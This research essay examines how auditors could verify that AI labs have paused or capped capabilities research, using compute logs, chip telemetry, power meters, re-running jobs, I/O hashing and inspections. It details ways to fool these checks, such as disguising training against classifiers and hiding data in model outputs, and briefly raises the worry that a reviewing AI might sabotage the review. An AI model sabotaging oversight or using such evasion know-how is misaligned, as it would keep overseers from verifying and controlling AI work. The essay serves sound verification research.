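A lab with 500,000 H100-equivalents has 168 million H100-equivalent hours to account for in a two-week report. If its log contains 150 million and the lab estimates that 7% of its compute was idle, about 6 million hours, or nearly 4% of the total, remain unexplained. The gap might come from a broken logging system or from a secret training run. Dean and Larsen propose that the report list every discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve, explain how the company made its estimate, and give a likely error rate.

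The calculation depends on an accurate count of the available chips, and the auditor shouldn't rely on the lab for that count. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These companies keep their own records and bill the labs, so an auditor can compare the bills with the lab's log. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own their chips, so an auditor there would need purchase records and visits to data centres.

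Auditors can't settle a dispute about a lab's compute use from the chips' own records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explains that even the H100 has no sealed log of what it has done. Whoever controls the machine a chip is installed in can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. An auditor who distrusts the lab's software therefore needs separate measurements, such as the electrical readings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

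It isn't obvious who could do this work. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors are becoming central to plans for controlling frontier AI, while the systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should be less of a problem for counting chip-hours than for testing models, because auditors can count hours on an H100 the same way whatever the lab runs on it. It is likely to be more of a problem for sorting the jobs, since a new kind of research may not fit any existing category.

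Penalties for lying would help the auditor. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under California's SB 53, then move it to a document where false statements carry real liability, such as their financial reports. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board will want to be sure they aren't lying. That is plausible, and the checking would also help against employees who were hiding work from their managers, but it would help much less if the executives had decided to cheat.

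### Missing chips, outside chips and wrong labels

Dean and Larsen don't think these basic steps are enough to verify a slowdown. A lab under a tight cap could gain a lot by misreporting its research, whereas an unrestricted lab gains little. Their diagram marks seven possible attacks on the system, five of them on the logging.

A lab could evade the logging simply by running a job on machines that don't have the logging software. It might also claim that busy chips are idle. Dean and Larsen allow 7% for idle compute, which in a lab with 500,000 H100-equivalents is 35,000, enough for a large secret run. To catch these evasions, an auditor can count the chips independently, compare the count with the log, and measure whether supposedly idle chips are drawing power. The auditor also has to look for whole data centres that the lab never mentioned, which won't show up in bills from known suppliers.

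Dean and Larsen worry more about compute that a lab buys from outside, because a company could exploit it without lying outright. A lab could pay a contractor to run experiments and leave the contractor's chips out of its own account. It could also pay a rival to run coding agents for its researchers, and the rival would list that work as serving customers. If two labs each used 10% of their compute to run the other's research agents, both could accurately report that 10% as external inference.

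To close this gap, Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly state that the company isn't doing such things, so that a lab using the loophole would have to lie. An auditor could check the statement by looking for payments to cloud companies, contractors and other AI developers. The swap between two labs would be easiest to find if the same auditor could see both labs' logs, or if every lab had to identify the AI developers among its customers.

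Misclassified projects are a similar concern. A team that wants more chips may describe its work as safety research and half believe it, and a manager who has to meet a 20% target may not ask many questions. Under the proposal, the company would also state that it isn't misclassifying projects, and the random sample of projects in each report would be a further check.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. That does seem right about the amount, for a lab that rents its chips from large cloud companies. Verifying the allocation will probably take longer, because it depends on labels that the lab writes.

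### Drawing 30 projects

An auditor is much more likely to find a large mislabelled project by drawing the 30 or so projects in proportion to their compute than by giving each an equal chance. Suppose a lab has 1,000 projects that it says aren't capabilities research, and one mislabelled project uses 10% of their combined compute. Thirty draws with equal chances would find that project only 3% of the time, but drawing in proportion to compute would find it 96% of the time.

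If several projects together make up the mislabelled 10%, the chance that a sample contains none of them is still 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If only 2% of the compute is mislabelled, that chance rises to 55%. Taking six samples lowers it to 3%, but at one report every two weeks that takes 12 weeks, and a six-week pause would produce only three samples.

The table also shows what happens if reviewers recognise only half of the mislabelled projects they draw.

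| Mislabelled share | Reviewers recognise | Missed by one report | Missed by three | Missed by six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | Half | 21% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | All | 55% | 16% | 3% |
| 2% | Half | 74% | 40% | 16% |

The rows for half recognition are probably still too favourable. They assume that reviewers get a fresh chance to spot the problem each time, but a lab could use the same misleading description in every report. Someone who accepted "a study of how models represent uncertainty" in January will probably accept it again in February. Sampling would work better if the auditor could read the code behind each description and if each sample went to different reviewers.

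It also helps to work out how much mislabelled compute the sample could miss. After pacing, the invented lab uses 11% of its compute for research that doesn't count as capabilities work. If the lab has 500,000 H100-equivalents, this category uses 55,000 of them, and 2% of that is 1,100. Over two weeks at 40% of peak speed, 1,100 H100s can perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, five times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the lab mislabelled 30,000 H100-equivalents, they would make up more than half the category, and even careless reviewers would probably notice. A lab that wanted to hide work on that scale would do better to leave it out of the log, because the sample includes only logged work.

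Sampling by compute also nearly always misses small experiments, including ones like many of those in Barnett's study. A project using eight H100s would have about a 0.4% chance of appearing in any one report and about an 11% chance of appearing at least once in a year. An auditor could draw a second sample that gave every project an equal chance, but with thousands of small projects it would still miss most of them.

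### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They base this figure on reasoning about how well a stronger auditing system would work, not on a trial in which anyone tried to cheat one.

The EU's 30% margin for estimates of training compute is much looser, but companies have less reason to cheat there. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, sets itself a target of at most 10% error in inferring an H100's compute from the chip's power use in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. A government-funded institute would plan attacks on Lucid's system without showing Lucid the plan, and would publish the results even if they were bad. A similar exercise would be a good test of the 6% claim. Researchers could hide known jobs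 in a willing lab and see how many the auditors found.

A lab could exploit missing chips, outside chips and wrong labels at the same time, and the hidden amounts would add up. To keep the total error within 6%, auditors could miss only about 2% on average from each. For a lab with 500,000 H100-equivalents, that is 10,000 chips missing from the log, another 10,000 rented through a contractor, and 10,000 doing capabilities work under a safety label.

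To see what 6% amounts to, assume that it means 6% of all the lab's compute and that the chips run at 40% of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second:

500,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second

At that rate, the whole lab performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 83 minutes. In a day, it performs about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and 6% of that is slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup>. A 6% error could therefore hide one training run a day of the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. If the lab trained with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent, the chips could work about twice as fast and the lab could hide two such runs a day.

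A cheating lab would probably prefer one large run. Over two weeks, 30,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and over a six-week pause, 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is more than ten times what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would be hard to hide that many chips working on one job from the lab's own engineers, but the figures in a disclosure might look normal.

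How much this matters depends on what the lab has promised. Suppose it has agreed to limit capabilities work to 20% of its compute but actually uses 26%, which is still far below the 66% it started with. The extra compute would speed up research by about an eighth if labour stayed the same, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. A regulator could allow for this by setting the cap a little lower.

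If the lab has promised to stop capabilities research completely, the same error is much worse. The lab could report zero while actually using 6% of its compute, which is an eleventh of what it used for capabilities before. By the formula, capabilities research would then continue at about a third of its former speed. Even if the true speed were lower, a disclosure with a 6% error couldn't show that the research had stopped.

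It would be even weaker evidence that a lab had kept to a limit on the size of training runs, because a single forbidden run can fit within the margin of error. An auditor enforcing such a limit has to examine individual jobs and check for large groups of connected chips, and would use the percentages mainly to decide where to look.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further and argues that such totals, for example the shares of compute used for training and inference, provide little information about whether a country is obeying an agreement. It calls instead for evidence about each job, in a form that nobody can later swap for a different record. The paper is about verification between two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, which is harder than an American auditor checking an American lab.

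This is a fair criticism of a published chart, but less so of the log behind it, which covers individual jobs. The remaining weakness is that the lab keeps the log and could edit it before the auditor arrives. To prevent this, the lab could send the auditor a hash of each day's entries, as annawang suggested for model checkpoints. The lab could still make a false entry, but only on the day itself, before it knew which jobs the auditor would ask about.

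### What labs disclose today

No leading lab yet publishes a regular, audited breakdown of its compute, so outsiders have to estimate even the total. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A 6% error in that estimate could leave 102,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. Those could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day, about as much as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

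Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but probably still over a million H100-equivalents. The totals for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are less clear because their parent companies, which own about a third of the world's AI compute, divide it among AI development, cloud customers and other uses. Epoch AI isn't sure that the two labs use even half of that compute.

Epoch AI estimates the total compute of five leading developers from power figures, financial filings and the work of outside analysts. Each total combines research, training and inference. It can show that a lab is growing, but it would not change if the lab stopped all its research and used those chips to serve customers.

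Anthropic has revealed somewhat more, in the financial filing that Gan used and in its estimate of how much research compute goes to safety. The estimate is closer to what Dean and Larsen want, but it covers only one week. To disclose this every two weeks, a lab would have to label its compute in the same way all year and have an auditor check the labels.

Current laws focus on the cost or compute of developing models rather than on a lab's total compute use. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in the EU, California, New York and Michigan that use such thresholds. A company can accurately calculate the training compute behind one model without revealing anything about the thousands of experiments it is running for the next.

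Labs would also have to agree on which chips to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on compute that OpenAI doesn't directly control. Epoch AI says its estimates for the developers concerned could change by around 10% to 25% depending on whether it counts this kind of compute. Suppose a lab uses 20 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities work. If it also counts 25 units that a partner uses to serve its models, its capabilities share falls to 16%, although its research hasn't changed.

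## Checking from the chips whether a model is being trained

An auditor who doubts a lab's job log can look for evidence in the chips. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from signals such as its power draw, memory use and traffic with other chips. This doesn't require reading the lab's code, because training a model and running one put different demands on the hardware.

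### How training differs from running a model

To run a model, a chip does a forward pass, which calculates what should come next in a piece of text. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and then an update, which makes those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it.

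Training also needs more memory than running a model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. To train all the parameters by a common method, a lab also has to store the proposed changes to them and a running average of earlier changes, which brings the total to about 1.1 terabytes.

In a large training run, each group of chips works on different data, and the groups must combine their results before the next step. The chips draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging data, in a cycle that lasts about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model of this cycle based on published measurements. In the model, power falls by about 30% between bursts of calculation in pretraining and by about 80% in fine-tuning, which usually has a slower cycle. Inference has no regular cycle like this,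 because requests arrive at random and vary in length.

| Work | Traffic between chips | Memory | Power draw | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Heavy and regular across the whole run | Weights and training records | Regular swings | Thousands of chips for weeks or months |
| Fine-tuning | The same pattern among fewer chips | The same, or much less if only a few added weights change | Slower, deeper swings | One chip to hundreds, for hours or days |
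| Reinforcement learning | Heavy among the chips that update the model, which also send new weights to the others | Training records on some chips only | A mixture of training and inference | A few chips to thousands, for hours to weeks |
| Inference | Heavy only within the group of chips that holds one copy of the model | Weights and the text in progress | Irregular | Any number of chips, indefinitely |

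### Why reinforcement learning looks like serving customers

Reinforcement learning consists mostly of running the model, because it has to attempt a batch of tasks before each update to its weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), cites measurements in which generating the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time. In the researchers' own smaller test, it took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning.

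*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that when its developers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to reason, a typical step took 889 seconds, 770 of which were spent generating text. Across the project, this kind of training took 1,697 chip-hours, not counting failed attempts. All other pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training took 327 chip-hours, although the developers had started from existing models.

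The chips that generate a model's attempts during training behave much like chips that serve customers. They run the same software and, according to *SortedRL* (2026), are also limited by memory speed. *ReFlow* (2026) describes newer systems that generate attempts on one set of chips while another set updates the model. If a lab trained a model on 10,000 chips this way and 8,000 of them only generated text, a classifier could label every chip correctly and still report that only 2,000 were training.

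An inspector who could see the network traffic would have more evidence. In training, the chips that generate output need new weights every few updates, whereas a model that serves customers can stay the same for weeks. The output from these chips also goes to a grader and then to the training chips instead of leaving the building.

### Tests of workload classification

Tang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a classifier could tell machine learning from other kinds of computing, but they didn't show whether it would still work if someone disguised the job. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested both how accurate a classifier was and whether it still worked on disguised jobs. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency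 mining. Once a second, they read nine of the chips' built-in measurements, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

About 3% of readings from other work still caused false alarms. At that rate, the classifier would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment in a lab serving customers on 100,000. An inspector would have to look for chips that stayed flagged, or large groups flagged together.

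Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier in response. In the first two rounds, a classifier that had learned only from undisguised work caught between 0% and 96% of the hidden training, depending on the disguise. Later versions did much better, even against disguises that weren't in their training data. The hardest disguises to detect came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked. In one, the evader kept a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Disguises of this kind evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the classifier had learned from some of them, it caught between 43% and 87% of the training hidden by other disguises of this kind.

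Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the improved classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because any sizable forbidden run needs many chips. However, the tests used at most eight chips at once.

Readings from the chips are worthless if the lab forges them, for example by replaying a recording of ordinary inference while it trains a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by using a sensor that an inspector could own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, when the chip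 mostly moves data in and out of memory and its power draw briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four disguises, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. A classifier trained on three of the disguises usually caught the fourth at least 99% of the time. The exception was mixing a lot of inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught this disguise 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the dip in power. But they wrote that rule knowing which disguise it had to detect, and a lab might use a disguise they hadn't thought of.

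An inspector can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, without having to guess how a lab might disguise training. Tom Kimpson tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using recordings of the current supplied to a chip that was either idle or running a small model. The check caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among the inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

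This method requires the lab to declare every kind of job it runs. Ordinary non-AI computing set off Kimpson's alarm nearly all the time, and so did processing customers' prompts when Kimpson left that out of the recordings. A lab that serves one finished model could probably supply recordings of every kind of job, but a lab whose researchers try something new every day would set off the alarm constantly.

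The lab could also sabotage the recordings. Kimpson set the alarm's threshold using recordings of 28 minutes of permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the alarm miss the best-disguised run completely. The alarm still caught undisguised training and showed no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the lab make the recordings, and later test the alarm with training that is hard to spot.

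### Measuring a whole building

A meter on the cable into a data centre would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter could detect at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work between updates, which broke up the regular rhythm in the readings and hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples. A full day of monitoring still detected 87% of these runs. In a small experiment, training this way also took nearly twice as much compute to reach the same result.

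The simulations may be too favourable, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and had to make up their own model of inference. They also didn't test a lab that used batteries to smooth its power draw.

Even an excellent meter would be hard to rely on during a partial pause. It would detect permitted fine-tuning and small training runs as well as forbidden ones, and its readings wouldn't easily show how large each was. Running a big batch of test questions through a model, as labs do in safety evaluations, can also produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

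Energy use is also a poor measure of how much computing the chips have done, because some operations need much less energy than others. Multiplying by zero takes less energy than multiplying ordinary numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less than 16-bit. A lab could declare a job, run it on data that needs little energy to process, and use the energy saved for secret work.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether energy use reveals hidden work on Nvidia A100s. They hid work equal to 41% of what the chip could have done at full speed in its declared number format, and the total energy was still consistent with the declared work alone. Their worst-case estimate was 116%, which can exceed 100% because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. If inspectors re-ran the declared job to measure how much energy it needed, the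 worst case would fall to 34%. With further assumptions about the hidden work, it would fall to about 6%. Both lower figures depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors can't yet measure reliably enough to trust.

### Saving snapshots and re-running part of a job

Repeating part of a job gives much stronger evidence than watching its power draw. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how to do this for large training runs:

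1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and records a hash of it.
2. The lab keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their hashes.
4. The lab shows which training record each hash belongs to.
5. The lab and the inspectors together repeat a short stretch of that training and check that it leads to the same weights.

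If the lab can't account for a hash, the chip has done something the lab didn't declare. If it can, the inspectors know how much compute and what data went into the model, and can check both against the terms of the pause.

Random chip inspections work well against large runs. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of a lab's 100,000 chips, inspecting 300 chips would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the run used eight chips, the chance would be about 2%. Shavit didn't try to cover small-scale training, partly because that would mean monitoring people's personal computers.

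A dishonest lab might invent a training record to fit weights it had produced another way. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check that the data in a record is genuine. The lab has to commit in advance to the seed for the random choices made during training, so that it can't pick a convenient one afterwards. Inspectors can also test an intermediate version of the model on the data it had supposedly just trained on. Models do unusually well on recent examples for a short time, so if the model does no better on these than on other data, the record is probably false. In experiments, the checks caught every published attack on earlier methods of this kind.

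Proof of training data could help an inspector check whether a lab had trained its main model on material from a dangerous-capability test. It can't be used to check a model the lab doesn't disclose, so Shavit's scheme starts from the chips rather than the models a lab chooses to show.

Inspectors can also check inference by repeating it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting thieves who smuggle a model's weights out in its answers. The lab logs every request and answer, along with the model version, code version and random seed. An isolated server then repeats a random sample, and staff investigate large differences. During a pause, the same system could confirm that chips assigned to answer requests had done so. But a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would also pass the test,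 because they are genuine outputs of the model, so the inspector would still have to find out who received them.

### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later choose some hashes at random, and the lab would have to give the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the declared work produced it. If the lab had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would reveal this about 96% of the time.

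The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, though it wouldn't directly stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could still hide about 40 megabits of data a second in its ordinary answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is possible because inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they repeat a job. The leak should shrink as labs adopt software that gives exactly the same answer every time, such as the software DeepSeek released for one of its models in 2026.

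A much smaller leak would be enough to get around a pause on research, because a lab that secretly compares two training methods may only need one bit to learn which worked better. Taps on the cables between chips would be more useful for this kind of pause, because they would record data from the experiment itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include such taps among six largely independent ways to verify a treaty, but say that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

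### Hardware that can serve models but not train large ones

Inspectors could also try to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but each group's link to the outside would be just fast enough to carry text.

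Training a model requires far more traffic between groups of chips than generating text does. If each chip wrote 2,000 tokens a second, a group of 128 would produce about a megabyte of text a second. One full update to a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a link of that speed. An ordinary training run makes an update every second or so. If inspectors limited traffic in both directions, the slow link would also hamper large-scale reinforcement learning, because the chips generating text couldn't receive new weights fast enough.

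Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which Scher and Thiergart count among the main difficulties for verification. A group of 128 chips could also train models by itself. At 40% of their peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a little over two days and 10<sup>23</sup> in about 23 days. The limit would not stop fine-tuning or most of the small experiments in Barnett's study of algorithmic innovations, so it suits a ban on large runs much better than a ban on capabilities research.

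Chips designed only for inference would be more restrictive, since even a small group of them couldn't train a model efficiently. But they would take years to develop and install, and a lab that switched to them entirely would have to give up safety research that involves training. It might be quicker to attach a secure processor to each existing chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in less than two years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes secure areas that could confirm particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data.

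### Readiness and trade secrets

The methods that reveal most about a job also tend to put the lab's secrets at most risk.

| Method | Readiness | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings | Tested on up to eight chips at once, but needs protection against forgery | Low, since they contain no code, data or weights |
| Outside power sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Fairly low, though physical signals can reveal a model's design |
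| Snapshots and re-running | A design that needs secure chips and a facility both sides trust | High, unless the facility keeps the records from the inspectors |
| Proof of training data | Tested in research experiments | High, since the checks use the training data and unfinished models |
| Re-running inference | Possible inside a lab, but harder for outsiders to trust | Moderate, since the server needs the weights and customers' requests |
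| Taps on outside cables | A design that nobody has yet tested | Low for hashes, higher when inspectors ask for the data behind them |
| Limits on links between chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment and regular inspections | Low, since nobody has to see the code |
| Inference-only chips | Needs years of development | Low |

A facility that both sides trust would be hard to set up. If the United States and China wanted to re-run each other's training, both would have to believe that the computers there weren't rigged to misreport results or copy the models. An American regulator checking an American lab could use a secure government site, although the lab might still worry about leaks. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most chip-based methods until research on those methods has made substantial progress.

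### The purpose of a small experiment

A lab that fine-tunes a model on eight chips for six hours may be teaching it to admit uncertainty, finding out whether it could help to design a virus, or making it better at programming. The power draw, memory use and network traffic could be almost identical in all three cases. Chip signals also can't show whether the model learned anything. Kimpson's check flagged real training, but it also flagged a run that threw away every update.

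By re-running the job, an inspector would learn exactly what code and data the lab had used, but someone would still have to read them and decide whether the work was allowed. Anthropic's pause stopped a large pretraining run and let smaller research continue. For a pause like that, chip monitoring could help show that thousands of chips weren't pretraining a model together, but it couldn't show that the smaller research was for safety.

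### Chips that nobody has declared

All these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. This is their largest weakness between rival states, because a government can build a data centre on a military base, refuse to let foreigners in and imprison anyone who talks about it. The police, customs officers and electricity companies that might notice the data centre all answer to that government.

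A hidden site wouldn't have to be very large. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is more than California's threshold for a frontier model. Those chips would have less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, which is less reliable, partly because a developer can train one model across several small sites. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could register new ones at the factory. They could also count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to check that none are removed. In the longer run, inspectors might verify a chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies it.

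Tracking helps less with chips that companies have already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands sold by then lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. Old chips matter less as newer ones get faster, but better training methods let a lab do more with hidden chips. A country that starts tracking late may therefore have an unknown number of untracked chips for years.

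A known domestic lab would find it much harder to hide a data centre. The government can demand sales records from chipmakers, bills from cloud companies and contracts from electricity suppliers, then compare them with what the lab declared. Ten thousand H100s would have cost about $300 million at 2025 prices, and spending that much is hard to conceal from accountants and investors. The lab would also need engineers to run the site, and any of them could report it.

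Small clusters remain a problem even then. An employee could rent eight chips abroad to test a forbidden idea, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But to use the idea in a frontier model, the lab would have to run it on its declared chips, where it would appear in the training code.

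## Inspecting code, records, staff and models

An inspector has to read code and planning documents and talk to staff to learn why a lab used its chips as it did, because even a complete record of what the chips did wouldn't show that. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking what declared chips are running, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

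Scher wrote the list with a treaty in mind, but much of it would also work for inspecting a single known lab. If a lab has promised to stop capabilities research while it continues to serve customers and do safety research, an inspector could expect to find roughly the following.

| Method | If the lab has paused | If the lab is still advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the lab | Teams discuss safety tests and products | Teams compare small training runs and plan the next large one |
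| Plans registered in advance | Jobs match the plans | Jobs have no plan, or go far beyond it |
| AI review of code and logs | Flags turn out to be false alarms | Some flags lead to new training methods |
| Review of training runs | Runs use methods known before the pause | Runs use methods nobody has declared |
| Records kept for audit | Notes, code changes and job logs fit together | Records have gaps or late edits |
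| Signed statements | Staff in the relevant jobs sign | Somebody refuses or wants different wording |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Accounts agree with the logs | Accounts conflict, or somebody reports a project |
| Capability tests | Scores stay roughly level | Scores rise without an explanation |

### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside a lab with roughly the access of an employee. They can read internal messages, attend planning meetings and ask people what they are working on. Scher cites the precedent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Amodei prefers the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" in a September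 essay that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes.

An AI lab is harder to inspect than a nuclear power plant because it has hundreds of projects that change from week to week, rather than a fixed design and written operating limits. A handful of evaluators can't follow every project, so they should spend most of their time on whatever looks odd in the logs and code reviews. They are also the people most likely to learn things nobody writes down. For example, an evaluator might hear over lunch that the training team has been waiting for the results of a supposed safety project.

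### Plans filed before the work and records kept after it

Under pre-registration, a lab describes each research project to inspectors before starting it. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also remove an excuse for breaking the rules. If forbidden research happens anyway, either the inspectors misjudged the plan or the lab avoided registering it, which would itself be a serious violation.

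Suppose a lab registers 12 small training runs to find out whether honesty training persists after later fine-tuning, but its logs show 90 runs, most of which vary the optimiser and measure mathematics scores. An inspector can see that the project has changed without guessing at anyone's motives. If the researchers had an honest reason to change it, they could have filed an amendment before starting the extra runs.

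Pre-registration helps least with research whose effects nobody can predict, and it could delay safety work. Scher's precedents, ethics boards for research on people and the approval of clinical trials, are both slow, though Scher expects automation to make reviews of AI research much faster. A two-week review would take up a third of a six-week pause. It would be better to let clearly exempt projects start at once and review them later.

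Scher also suggests requiring labs to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and to hand over any that inspectors request. Labs would probably accept this more readily than embedded auditors, but it provides weaker evidence. A cryptographically signed ledger of the lab's code would make past changes harder to falsify. Inspectors could also compare the records with the lab's products. If a lab releases a model that costs half as much to run as the last one, its records should include the work that made this possible.

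Records are also the best evidence that a lab has delayed something. To check Anthropic's claim that it postponed a training run, an inspector could ask for chip reservations, staffing plans and budgets from October and see whether the run was scheduled to start in November. Documents written after the announcement would be much weaker evidence, because by then the company had a reason to make the delay look real.

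### Reviewing code and logs with AI

Scher thinks automated review would be the best way to monitor declared organisations. An AI system could read a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents. Classifiers could also check how the lab uses its own models, because a researcher who asks an AI agent to design an experiment leaves a written record of the request and the agent's work. Many labs already run classifiers to catch misuse and could fairly easily extend them to forbidden AI research. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers cover everything.

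If violations are rare, even a good reviewer will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab runs 20,000 jobs a week and 20 of them break the rules. A reviewer who catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted jobs would flag 18 violations and about 200 permitted jobs.

| | Lab with 20 violations | Lab with none |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 18 | 0 |
| Permitted jobs flagged | about 200 | 200 |
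| Total flags | about 218 | 200 |

In the cheating lab, only one flag in 12 is real. The total is also nearly useless as evidence, because false alarms vary in number from week to week. If they occur independently, an honest lab would get 218 or more flags about one week in ten.

Inspectors therefore have to investigate the flags. At half an hour each, 218 flags take 109 hours, or about a week's work for three inspectors. If they only had time for 50, chosen at random, they would still have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 18 real violations. But if the lab ran only two forbidden jobs that week, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40%, so a small, careful project could go unnoticed for some time.

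If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, nearly half the flags would be real. A second AI reviewer could lower the rate that far if it made different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers built on the same model would probably both flag the same unusual code by mistake.

The 90% catch rate is an assumption, but inspectors could measure the real one by planting known violations among the jobs. If the reviewer found 45 out of 50, its true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The test would only cover the kinds of violation the inspectors thought of. A lab could spread a new method across several files, or add comments meant to mislead the reviewer. Scher also worries that the reviewing AI might sabotage the process, and that outsiders couldn't confirm that every job had gone through it.

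### Looking for new methods in training runs

Scher suggests that inspectors receive the code for training on large, monitored clusters and check it for methods that were unknown when the restrictions began. This is meant to catch a lab that develops a method on hidden chips and then uses it on declared ones. Software could do most of the comparison without showing the code to people.

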